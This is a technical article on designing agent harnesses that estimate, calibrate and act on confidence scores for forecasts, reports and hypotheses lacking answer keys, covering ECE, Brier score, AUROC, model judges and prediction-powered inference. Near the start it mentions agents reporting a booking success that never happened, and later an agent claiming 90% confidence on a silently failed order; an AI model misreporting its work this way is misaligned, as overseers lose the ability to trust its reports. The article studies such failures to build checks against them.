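# Building agent harnesses that act on calibrated trust when answers cannot be checked

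## Harnesses, calibrated trust and the missing answer key

An agent harness is the software around a language model that gives it tools and memory, runs it step by step, and determines what happens to its output. A coding agent's harness can run tests and reject code that fails them. Much of the work people now give agents, such as forecasts, long reports and scientific hypotheses, has no such test. Building a harness for this work means estimating how likely each output is to be right, comparing those estimates with outcomes wherever outcomes exist, and using the estimates to decide whether the harness releases the output, sends it for checking or holds it back.

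In one prompt from *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026), Bitcoin has closed at $68,853.96 on 13 February 2026, and a client asks whether the price will be higher in 30 days. The prompt includes a panel of technical indicators, and the agent can answer with a probability, run a web search that cannot return future information, or decline. Suppose the agent answers "higher, 60%". Nobody can check this before the middle of March, but the harness has to act today. It can pass the answer to the client, query a second model, refer the matter to an analyst, or withhold the answer. A harness with no rule for such cases will usually pass the answer on.

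### What a harness controls

The word "harness" has no settled definition. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the common formula that an agent is a model plus a harness, which makes everything except the model part of the harness. It also records a narrower usage, which covers only the code that calls the model, handles its tool calls and stops it. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) proposes a stricter test with four conditions. The system must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model tools to perceive and change something outside itself, manage what enters and leaves the model's context, and contain at least one control mechanism that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes what the harness determines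 in practice, which includes what the model sees, where the system stores its state, when validation runs, how the system recovers from failures and when the run may stop. A trajectory is the full sequence of one run, from the starting state through every action and observation.

De Macedo's fourth condition addresses a familiar failure, where an agent meets an obstacle and reports a success that never happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that ends its trajectory with "Your flight has been booked". The outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the database, which the harness can query. The database serves as an answer key, a source of correct answers that code can consult when the agent acts.

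Some writers want the harness to stay out of such questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) leaves reasoning entirely to the model and describes a harness that "does not second-guess model outputs". This is reasonable where something downstream will catch the errors, but in the Bitcoin case nothing will catch them in time. The alternative is a gate, a rule in the harness that selects an action based on a probability. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the simplest form, which is to answer if the confidence score reaches a threshold and otherwise abstain, verify or defer.

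One might instead ask the model to make this choice itself in its response. Aggarwal's results suggest that its choice would then depend on things that should not matter. Across twelve frontier models, the share of cases in which the model chose to answer an unpredictable question rose from 6.5% with the bare question to 54.0% with a full panel of data, while the stated probabilities barely moved. In a related experiment, models answered in 36.8% of cases when given a panel of invented numbers, 37.6% when given genuine data and 24.5% when given no panel. However, Aggarwal counted any answer as a commitment, including a probability close to 50%, which a forecaster could well defend. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% are counted, the share with the full panel falls to 7.5%. Four of the twelve models never committed under any panel. Even so, the layout of the prompt changed how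 often models answered, and a fixed rule based only on the stated probability would have been steadier.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on the confidence they state. Models received one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 10, answering has a positive expected score only when confidence exceeds about 91%. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties, and instructing them to use their confidence when deciding made a negligible difference. The researchers then applied the payoff-maximising rule to the same stated confidence from outside the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, went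 from −0.517 to −0.169 on a scale that divides out the size of the penalty. All ten scores still fell below zero, the score for abstaining on every question, because the models' stated confidence was far above their accuracy.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found evidence on the other side in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They asked four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than other features of the question did. One model, Gemma 3 27B, abstained less when the researchers strengthened its internal confidence signal and more when they weakened it. The models also used their confidence to apply thresholds stated in the prompt. One possible explanation for the difference between the two studies is that Kumaran and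 colleagues supplied the threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues supplied only the penalty for an error and left the models to derive the threshold from it, though the studies also used different models and questions. Deriving the threshold takes one line of arithmetic, which harness code will perform the same way every time.

### Three ways to lack an answer key

A forecast can be checked only once the outcome is known. The Bitcoin question resolves on a known day under an undisputed rule, and no amount of searching before then can settle it. Aggarwal distinguishes such questions from those that merely lack a fact someone could supply. This distinction matters for a gate because sending the agent back to search is the right response to a missing fact but wastes money on a coin flip. Most interesting forecasting questions fall between the two, because research improves the probability but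 never brings it to 0 or 100%.

A program can check some claims in a long report against an answer key, such as a company's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about whether a report's synthesis is comprehensive, and that the correct answers used to grade a report shift as its reference material changes. A single confidence score for the whole report would combine the revenue figure with a causal explanation and perhaps a recommendation, so a reader could not tell from the score which of these to rely on.

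Testing a scientific hypothesis takes time and money. Suppose an agent proposes that an existing drug slows the growth of a particular tumour. A laboratory could spend months testing the idea in cells and then in animals, and specialists might still disagree about the result, since a negative result can mean either that the hypothesis is false or that the experiment was poor. The harness therefore has to help choose which hypotheses to test. Laboratory tests will probably expose a false hypothesis that the harness lets through, but if it rejects a true one, there will be no record of the error.

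These situations can occur together in one run, as when a market report contains a forecast, but they call for different responses. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the right response depends on the source of uncertainty, since an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, whereas a gap in the model's knowledge calls for retrieval or deferral, and that one number cannot by itself identify which response is needed. A harness therefore needs to record what kind of output it holds as well as how likely that output is to be right.

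### From trust in automation to calibrated trust

The idea of matching reliance to reliability is much older than language models. *The more you know* (2019), a study of automated driving, traces the idea of trust that corresponds exactly to a system's actual performance to Muir in 1987. The standard account is *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty, and reliance as the behaviour that may follow from it. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, which leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Trust that falls short of the system's capability is distrust, which leads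 to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

Lee and See add two requirements that also apply to harnesses. Trust should distinguish between levels of capability, so that a large difference in reliability leads to a large difference in trust. It should also be specific to the function and the moment. Calling an agent "reliable" overall is too broad, because an agent that copies revenue figures accurately may be poor at explaining why revenue fell, and its accuracy may change when its provider updates the model.

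A harness has no attitudes, so only the part of this account about reliance applies to it. For a harness, calibrated trust means relying on an agent's output only as far as its measured probability of being right warrants. The probability has to be measured because the number an agent gives when it writes "60%" is a confidence score. That score is meant to track the chance of being right, but it can be called a probability only after it has been compared with outcomes.

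### Measuring trust on ten predictions

The table below shows ten hypothetical agent outputs, each with a confidence score and the eventual verdict. The last column shows what would have happened if the agent had given every output a confidence score of 60%.

| Output | Confidence score | Right (1) or wrong (0) | Squared error | Squared error of a constant 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
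| B | 90% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| C | 90% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| D | 90% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| E | 90% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| F | 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| G | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| H | 20% | 1 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| I | 20% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| J | 20% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Mean | 61% | 0.6 | 0.207 | 0.240 |

**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Formally, Pr(right | score = p) = p for every score p that the agent uses. The agent in the table is slightly miscalibrated. Four of its five outputs at 90% were right, or 80%. Its outputs at 50% were right half the time, and those at 20% were right a third of the time.

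**Expected calibration error** (ECE) summarises these gaps. Outputs are grouped into bins by score, and ECE is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of cases. Here that gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.13, or about 0.09. This example has only three distinct scores, so each gets its own bin. With real data the analyst has to choose the bins, and Lin and colleagues caution that the choice can change which of two methods looks better.

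The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)², where cᵢ is the probability and yᵢ is the outcome, 1 or 0. It does not use bins. Lower is better, and the agent scores 0.207. For a forecast, yᵢ is usually 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and cᵢ is the probability the agent gave that event.

**Discrimination** depends only on the order of the scores, meaning whether right outputs tend to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure is **AUROC**, the chance that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The table's six right and four wrong outputs form 24 right-wrong pairs. The right output scores higher in 14 and ties in 7, so AUROC is 17.5/24, or about 0.73, where 0.5 would be chance.

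*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) defines **coverage** as the share of cases that score at or above the gate's threshold, and **selective risk** as the error rate among those cases. A gate set at 90% acts on five of ten outputs, one of which is wrong, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 20%. Lowering the gate to 50% raises coverage to 70% and risk to 29%. Acting on all ten outputs raises risk to 40%.

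A forecast can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, and the constant forecast in the last column is the extreme case. Six of the ten outputs were right, so a score of 60% on every output is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, which is better than the agent's. But its AUROC is 0.5, so it is useless for choosing between cases. A gate using it can only act on all ten outputs, at a risk of 40%, or on none, which leaves selective risk undefined. Lin and colleagues make the same observation in general terms, and a decomposition of the Brier score that they attribute to Murphy (1973) shows where the difference lies. The score equals a base-rate term that no forecaster can change, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating likely from unlikely cases. For the agent, this is 0.240 + 0.010 − 0.043 = 0.207. For the constant forecast, the last two terms are zero, so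 its score is 0.240.

A constant forecast can still be hard to beat. On the price questions whose outcomes Aggarwal could check, the models' stated probabilities scored worse than a climatological baseline, which always forecasts the historical frequency.

Miscalibration is easier to fix than weak discrimination. Relabeling the table's 90% as 80% and its 20% as 33% reduces the ECE to zero, which is inevitable because the correction comes from the same ten cases. The order of the outputs doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.73. Kumaran and colleagues note that temperature scaling, a standard correction, also improves ECE without changing AUROC. Fixing weak discrimination requires a better score, based on some signal that separates output E from outputs A to D.

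Without the third column of the table, one can still compute coverage, which only counts how often the gate opens, but not calibration, ECE, the Brier score, AUROC or selective risk. There is also no basis for replacing 90% with 80%. This is the central difficulty for a harness without an answer key, because calibration is a relation between scores and outcomes and cannot be established from the scores alone. The problem is harder for an agent, since Lin and colleagues point out that many of these metrics require a verdict on each step of a trajectory, which is often unavailable, and good calibration at each step does not guarantee good calibration for the whole run.

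The harness must therefore get outcomes from somewhere else, whether from earlier forecasts that events have since settled, a sample that experts check by hand, or similar tasks with known answers. This assumes that those cases resemble the new ones closely enough for the frequencies observed in them to still hold. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* warns that confidence estimates that are reliable on a benchmark may become unreliable when the task or the wording of the prompt changes. An agent that was right 80% of the time when it reported 80% confidence on last year's settled questions may therefore be wrong far more than one time in five at the same confidence on this year's.

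## Deciding what counts as correct and finding labels

A confidence score of 80% means little until the builder specifies which event it is the probability of. An agent might write in a market report that revenue fell because two large customers left, and give that sentence a score of 80%. The score could be the probability that the cited article supports the sentence, that an industry analyst would accept it, or that the customers' departure actually caused the fall. These events have different probabilities and take different evidence to settle. The builder's first step is therefore to choose one event and define it precisely enough that two people judging the same output from the same materials would usually reach the same verdict, which serves as the label.

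### What a definition leaves out

If "correct" means that the cited source supports the claim, a reader with the source open can check it in a few minutes. But this definition omits whether the source is right, whether better sources contradict it, and whether the claim matters to the argument, so an agent that quotes poor sources faithfully will score well. "An expert would accept this analysis" covers more of what a client wants, but experts sometimes accept plausible mistakes, and the definition leaves open which expert. Forecast questions have the clearest definition because their resolution rules fix in advance what will count as correct. The builder should record what a definition omits, because the gate that releases claims will omit it too. For example, a harness that releases claims with a 95% chance of source support may still release many false ones.

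*A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much can depend on the definition of "correct". The researchers had a small model, Qwen3-8B, solve mathematics problems, and two larger models labelled the same 6,845 solutions. Qwen2.5-32B matched sentences in a reference solution to sentences in the small model's solution and rated each match high, medium or low (1, 0.5 or 0). A solution counted as correct if its matches averaged at least 0.5. DeepSeek-V3.2 instead looked for the first erroneous step, and a solution counted as correct if it found none. The matching method passed 6,453 solutions (94%), while the error search passed 3,452 (50%). A solution labelled "correct" might therefore only resemble the reference, or only contain no error that the labelling model detected. Since different models did the labelling, the definitions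 may not explain the whole gap. The researchers trusted the error search more because the matching method had passed almost everything. Their suspicion is sensible, but it is no substitute for a check by mathematicians.

Even a careful rubric can have more than one valid reading. For example, "the conclusion is well supported" might mean that each step has a citation, or that the evidence as a whole favours the conclusion. *NL-PAC* (2026) describes work by Guerdan and colleagues (2025), who found that forcing raters to pick a single answer in such cases biases the validation of a model judge. A simple precaution is to have two experts label the same few dozen outputs before anyone labels more. If they disagree because they read the criterion differently, the builder can split it in two. If they still disagree when they read it the same way, the builder can define the event being predicted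 as "a randomly chosen expert would accept this".

### Where labels can come from

| Source of labels | Cost | Delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes that arrive later | Low | Days to years | Covers only questions that settle, and the agent may have changed by then |
| Expert audit sample | High | Days to weeks | Reflects the views of the particular experts |
| Artificial tasks with a planted answer | High to build, then low | Almost none | Planted answers may be easier to find than real ones |
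| Related tasks that have answers | Low | Almost none | The agent's accuracy may differ on the real task |
| Stronger model as reference | Low | Minutes | Penalises valid departures from the reference and repeats its errors |
| Model judge with a rubric | Low | Minutes | Systematic preferences, and errors shared with the agent |

Later outcomes are the best labels where they exist, but a new harness has none. Until they arrive, a builder can use planted answers or related tasks. For example, the builder can hide a known effect in a dataset and see whether a research agent finds it, or measure the agent on programming problems, where running the code shows whether the answer is correct. Whether the results carry over has to be tested. Ermilova and colleagues trained detectors of wrong answers in one domain and applied them in others, and describe the transfer as "heterogeneous rather than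 universal".

Expert labels come closest to the event most builders care about, but they are expensive and hard to reproduce. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a trusted label cost about 16 times as much as a judge's score. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to grade models on executive decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers and that an organisation gradually loses access to the original graders. A builder who expects to change the agent's model next year should therefore keep the audited outputs, the experts' written reasons and the exact instructions.

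### How far model judges agree with experts

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed using language models as judges because human ratings are slow and costly and no simple program can grade an open-ended answer that has no reference answer. A judge can compare two answers or score one. The paper warns that single scores are likely to fluctuate more than comparisons when the judge model changes. This is a problem for a harness, which usually has only one output and must decide whether it is good enough.

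Recent studies of model judges find anything from almost no agreement with experts to nearly as much as experts have with each other. Many report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *PRBench* (2025), experts and judges marked whether responses to 101 professional tasks met each criterion of a rubric. Among the judges, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 each reached a kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.54. The experts reached 0.59 with each other. The rubrics probably explain much of the judges' success, because the hard part is deciding what a good answer should contain, and a judge given a rubric only has to look for it.

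Agreement between judges and experts tends to be weaker when the judge has to assess quality more broadly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) had two experts rate 60 traces of agents planning experiments. For individual traces, the judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.41 and 0.54, while the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.73. The confidence intervals overlap, so the gap could be chance, but 60 traces are also too few to show that the judge is as good as an expert. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) tested twelve models. OLMo 2 32B agreed best with experts when comparing pairs of replies to the same post, but its kappa was only 0.107, and it was 0.056 when the model scored replies one at a time. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), judges mostly reached "fair" agreement with one legal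 expert, a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4, but the sample of 30 documents was too small to make even that figure reliable.

When experts disagree, their labels limit how well any judge can score. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of research reports written by AI systems, with five experts on each pair. Two experts who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. That rate implies a typical split of about 70 to 30, so even a judge that always picked the more popular report could match individual experts at most about 70% of the time. The judge in the study matched them 68% of the time, which is close to that ceiling, as far as ten pairs can show, but doesn't mean it was better than the experts. The ceiling also limits the harness, because if the event is "a randomly chosen expert would prefer this report", a calibrated probability will seldom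 be far above 70%, however good the agent is.

### Correcting a judge with a few expert labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method for combining many cheap labels with a few trusted ones. The judge labels every output, and experts label a random sample of them, the audit. The audit shows how far the judge's pass rate differs from the experts' pass rate on the same outputs, and the builder subtracts that difference from the judge's rate on everything else. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the estimate as

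corrected rate = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ),

where p̂ is the judge's pass rate on the n unaudited outputs, m is the number of audited outputs, and Ŷⱼ and Yⱼ are the judge's and the experts' verdicts on audited output j, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 1,000 unaudited outputs, and that an audit of another 100 gives these results:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
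|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The judge's pass rate in the audit is 10 points too high, so the corrected rate is 80% − 10% = 70%. The uncertainty in the corrected rate has two sources. The judge's pass rate on the 1,000 outputs contributes a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000 = 0.00016. The estimate of the judge's bias contributes a far larger variance. The judge and the audit labels disagree on 18 of 100 outputs and the average difference is 0.10, so this variance is (0.18 − 0.10²) / 100 = 0.0017. The total variance is 0.00186, and the 95% margin is 1.96 × √0.00186, or about 8.5 points.

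With the 100 expert labels alone, the builder would have estimated a rate of 70% with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 9.0 points. The thousand judge verdicts therefore narrowed the margin by half a point, about as much as 13 more expert labels would have. Chen and colleagues show that a tuned version of PPI does better by giving the judge less weight. It multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor chosen to minimise the variance, here about 0.57. The estimate stays at 70% and the margin falls to about 7.7 points, which would otherwise take about 137 expert labels.

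This judge is too inaccurate to save much labelling, but it is not bad by the standards of the studies above. It agrees with the experts on 82% of outputs, with a kappa of 0.53. That kappa is about the same as the weakest judge's on *PRBench* and not far below the agreement between the experts there.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) derive a rule of thumb in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that when the unaudited pool is large, the share of expert labels a judge saves is roughly the square of the correlation between its scores and the experts'. Their derivation is for differences between two systems, but the same algebra applies to a single pass rate. In the example, the correlation is 0.55, so tuned PPI could save at most about 30% of the labels. Saving half would take a correlation of 0.71. Gao and colleagues tested the method only on machine translation. The saving may also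 be limited for the strongest agents. According to *NL-PAC*, Dorner and colleagues (2025) proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can never reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

The stronger reason to use PPI is that uncorrected judges give estimates that are precise but wrong. In the example, the judge's own verdicts would give 80% with a margin of 2.5 points, an interval well above 70%. Chen and colleagues found the same problem in real data on people's choices between two chatbots' answers. They split the data at random 1,000 times, each time using a tenth of the human choices as the audit. For three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair, the judge's uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate, while the tuned PPI intervals contained it about as often as they should. Gao and colleagues report that a model-based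 translation metric's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 30% of the time.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions of PPI assume the choice of outputs to label for the audit does not depend on earlier results. A harness can easily break this assumption if its gate sends doubtful outputs to experts and the builder reuses their verdicts as the audit. The audit then consists of the hardest cases, and the correction will be wrong for the rest. The harness should therefore send experts a small random share of all outputs, including the ones it is confident about. It can audit doubtful outputs more heavily if it records each output's chance of selection, so that the analysis can weight the verdicts to compensate.

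The correction also goes out of date when a builder replaces the agent's model, so the new model needs a new audit even if the judge stays the same. Chen and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o-mini judged three pairs of chatbots by adding the share of human-labelled wins it recognised to the share of human-labelled losses it recognised. The sum is 1 for guessing and 2 for perfect judging, and it ranged from 1.14 to 1.43 across the pairs.

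PPI corrects an average but does not identify which of the 1,000 outputs are wrong. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a recovery rate of about 21% for a judge choosing the best of several outputs, where 100% would match perfect selection. Calibration also needs enough labels at each level of confidence. Splitting the 100 audited outputs evenly across five confidence bands leaves 20 in each, which gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points at a 70% pass rate.

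### Whether a harness can calibrate to a judge

A builder with a judge and no experts can still compute every statistic in this field, but the resulting probabilities describe the judge's verdicts. In the example, if the harness is calibrated to the judge, outputs it labels 80% would pass the judge 80% of the time and the experts 70% of the time. An ECE computed from the judge's verdicts would be zero, and running the judge on another 10,000 outputs would not reveal the gap. Labels called "ground truth" can have the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that human experts scored only 15 of the 54 cases in its code-quality test and that a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so agreement with the "truth" on that test is mostly agreement with a model.

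Ermilova and colleagues accept part of this objection. Their method calibrates a small "student" model against a large "expert" model, which they say is "not treated as an oracle". For each token (word fragment) the student writes, a calibrator uses the student's internal activations to estimate the chance that the expert would have written the same token in that position. The method then combines these estimates with ordinary measures of the student's confidence to produce 15 summary numbers per response. A classifier trained on labelled responses turns those numbers into a probability that the response is correct. After training, the method runs without the expert, so it takes little enough compute to use on every output.

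The researchers also prove that the token estimates approach the true probabilities as the data grow, but these are probabilities of matching the expert. A valid solution worded differently from the expert's counts as a series of mismatches, and a mistake that both models make counts as a match. The final classifier can correct for this only if its labels are good. For short computer programs, where the labels came from running the code, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on right and wrong responses, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.78. In medicine, where another model supplied the labels, it was between 0.66 and 0.84. In mathematics, a classifier trained on one batch of problems and tested on the next scored 0.52 with one set of model labels and 0.50 with the other. The researchers attribute these near-chance scores to a mismatch between the batches, since the share of solutions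 that passed the error search rose from 29% to 72%.

One reply to the objection is that a reference stronger than the agent makes few enough errors to ignore. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by using leading models' answers to mark other models on multiple-choice questions. Each reference model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A stronger reference therefore still biases the result towards overconfidence, and a harness built around the strongest available model has no stronger reference to use.

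Another reply is to remove biases that someone has already identified in the judge. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a prompt that named and described authority bias raised one judge's accuracy on tests of that bias from 0.510 to 0.748. Having the judge criticise and revise its own verdict raised its accuracy on tests of verbosity bias from 0.764 to 0.916. However, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a correction can do harm. On a set of machine-written summaries, length correlated at 0.79 with human quality scores, so removing the judge's preference for length made it worse at finding the best summaries. Only human labels could show whether that preference was a bias or reflected quality.

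The best reply is to calibrate the judge on trusted labels. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) shows that, in theory, this makes even a judge that is usually wrong useful. If the builder knows that a judge is right only 30% of the time on a yes-or-no question, reversing its verdicts gives a judge that is right 70% of the time. This answers the objection to using judges at all, but the point about calibration still stands, because the trusted labels have to come from outside the judge. The theory also assumes that the judges' errors are independent of each other given the true answer.

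### Why agreement among models is not a label

Polling several models can't reliably replace expert labels, because models often make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues tested 71 models on questions with four options and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Choosing the most accurate models for a panel therefore tends to make their errors less independent.

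*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that some of this overlap arises because almost any model is prone to certain wrong answers. This matters to a researcher testing whether two models share a flaw, but not to a harness, which will release the wrong answer whatever the cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

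The problem extends beyond multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate unknown quantities and found that different models' errors correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 on robust measures. If the errors had been independent, averaging 15 models would have cut the bias by a factor of 3.87, but on one set of questions averaging did not reduce the bias at all.

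High agreement among judges is therefore hard to interpret without human verdicts. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four judges ranked models on legal tasks almost identically, with a coefficient of concordance of 0.984 out of 1, which the paper takes as a sign that they were responding to real differences in quality. That may be right, since rankings average over many answers, but a shared preference for a certain style would produce the same figure. In the counterspeech study, the best judge agreed much more with the other models (mean kappa of 0.390) than with the experts (0.107).

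A harness can still use agreement as a confidence score if the builder tests it against labels, as they would any other score. If experts audit a random 50 of the outputs on which every judge agrees and reject 15 of them, a unanimous output has an estimated 70% chance of being right, with a margin of about 13 points.

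## Getting a confidence score out of an agent

With labels, a builder can measure how often an agent is right overall. But a gate acts on one output at a time, so it needs a score that tends to be higher for right outputs than for wrong ones. The score can come from the model's stated confidence, the probabilities it assigns to its words, agreement among repeated attempts, activity inside the network, or a second agent that reviews the work. Discrimination, or how well the score separates right outputs from wrong ones, matters most in choosing among these sources because miscalibration is easier to correct later.

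### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model how likely its output is to be right. This works with any model, adds only a line of text, and can be applied to a whole trajectory or a single answer. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes three ways to phrase the request. The model can give one probability for its answer, list several candidate answers with a probability for each, or divide 100% among the candidates and "none of the above". A single probability is easy to read, but the model may consider only the answer it has already given. Dividing 100% requires it to weigh that answer against others. For example, a model that attributes a fall in revenue to two departing customers would also have to assign probabilities to exchange rates, price cuts and causes it has not listed.

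Stated figures can be coarse. In one test in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a small model gave exactly 0.50 at the start of every task. Where the provider exposes token probabilities, the harness can compute a finer score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a formula for a model that states its confidence as a digit d from 0 to 9:

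c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05),

where P(d) is the probability that the model assigns to writing d. If it would write 9 with probability 0.6 and 7 with probability 0.4, the score is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87. The text alone would show only the 9.

The confidence an agent states is usually too high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found this for all three prompting methods it compared, and suggests that agents tend to justify an action once they have committed to it. The scores still helped to rank cases.

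How well an agent's stated confidence separates successful runs from failed ones seems to depend on whether failures leave traces in the run. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, asked four models for their confidence at the end of agent runs. AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.94 on ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple science experiments, and between 0.58 and 0.83 on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone and web apps. A failed AppWorld run often shows no sign of error. In one example from the paper, an agent orders groceries, receives a success code for every call and states 90% confidence, although it left out the delivery slot and the date defaulted to today. Forecasts, reports and hypotheses are probably closer to AppWorld, since a wrong one rarely produces an error message.

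### Token probabilities

A model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and a harness can use these as a score at no extra cost. The usual summary is the geometric mean, which *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) writes as

c = exp((1/L) Σ log pⱼ),

where L is the number of tokens and pⱼ is the probability of token j given the text before it. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 score 0.62. Their plain product is 0.15, and it would keep shrinking as the text got longer. The main obstacle is access, since most providers of frontier models do not expose these probabilities, according to Zhang and colleagues.

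This score measures how predictable the wording was, which is only loosely related to whether the claim is true. "Two large customers left" and "the company lost two major accounts" mean the same thing, but the model splits its probability between them. The score can therefore be low just because there are several ways to word the claim.

An agent acts over many turns, so a confidence score for the whole run has to be derived from the scores of individual turns. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested five models on four sets of tool-use tasks, three of which simulate customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. They scored each action from its tokens, then used the first, last, lowest or mean score as the score for the run. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecoms tasks, the mean of one token score gave an AUROC of 0.73, while its first-turn value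 gave 0.23, far worse than chance (0.5). The AUROC was below 0.5 in 91 of the 240 combinations of token score, rule for combining scores, model and task set. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) similarly found that uncertainty over a coding agent's next action did not track how much its results varied when the researchers replayed its runs.

A score called P(True) makes better use of the same access. In one extra call, the harness shows the model its own output, asks whether it is right, and reads the probability of the token "True". In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests, P(True) reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on the function-calling tasks but only 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks. The airline figures are rough because there were only 50 tasks, but they are a reason to test the score in each new domain.

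### Agreement in meaning

Another approach is to sample several answers and see how often they agree. For short answers, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, the score is simply the share of samples that match the answer in question. Free text needs a way to recognise that two sentences mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Lin and colleagues trace to Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024), does this by sorting the samples into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second model can judge. The harness then computes

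H = −Σ p(C) ln p(C),

where p(C) is the share of samples in group C. Suppose a harness asks five times why revenue fell:

| Sample | Answer | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two large customers left. | A |
| 2 | The company lost two major accounts. | A |
| 3 | Two of its biggest clients went elsewhere. | A |
| 4 | A stronger dollar cut the value of foreign sales. | B |
| 5 | The company lowered its prices. | C |

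The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95. Five answers with one meaning would give 0, and five different meanings would give ln 5, or 1.61. Comparing exact wording would also give 1.61 here, because no two sentences match. To get a score that rises with confidence, the builder can use 1 − H/ln 5, which is 0.41.

Entropy gives all the answers to a question the same score. The explanation about customers and the one about prices both get 0.41, although three samples support the first and only one supports the second. Before releasing an answer, a harness should therefore also record the share of samples that support it, which is 60% for the customer explanation and 20% for the price explanation.

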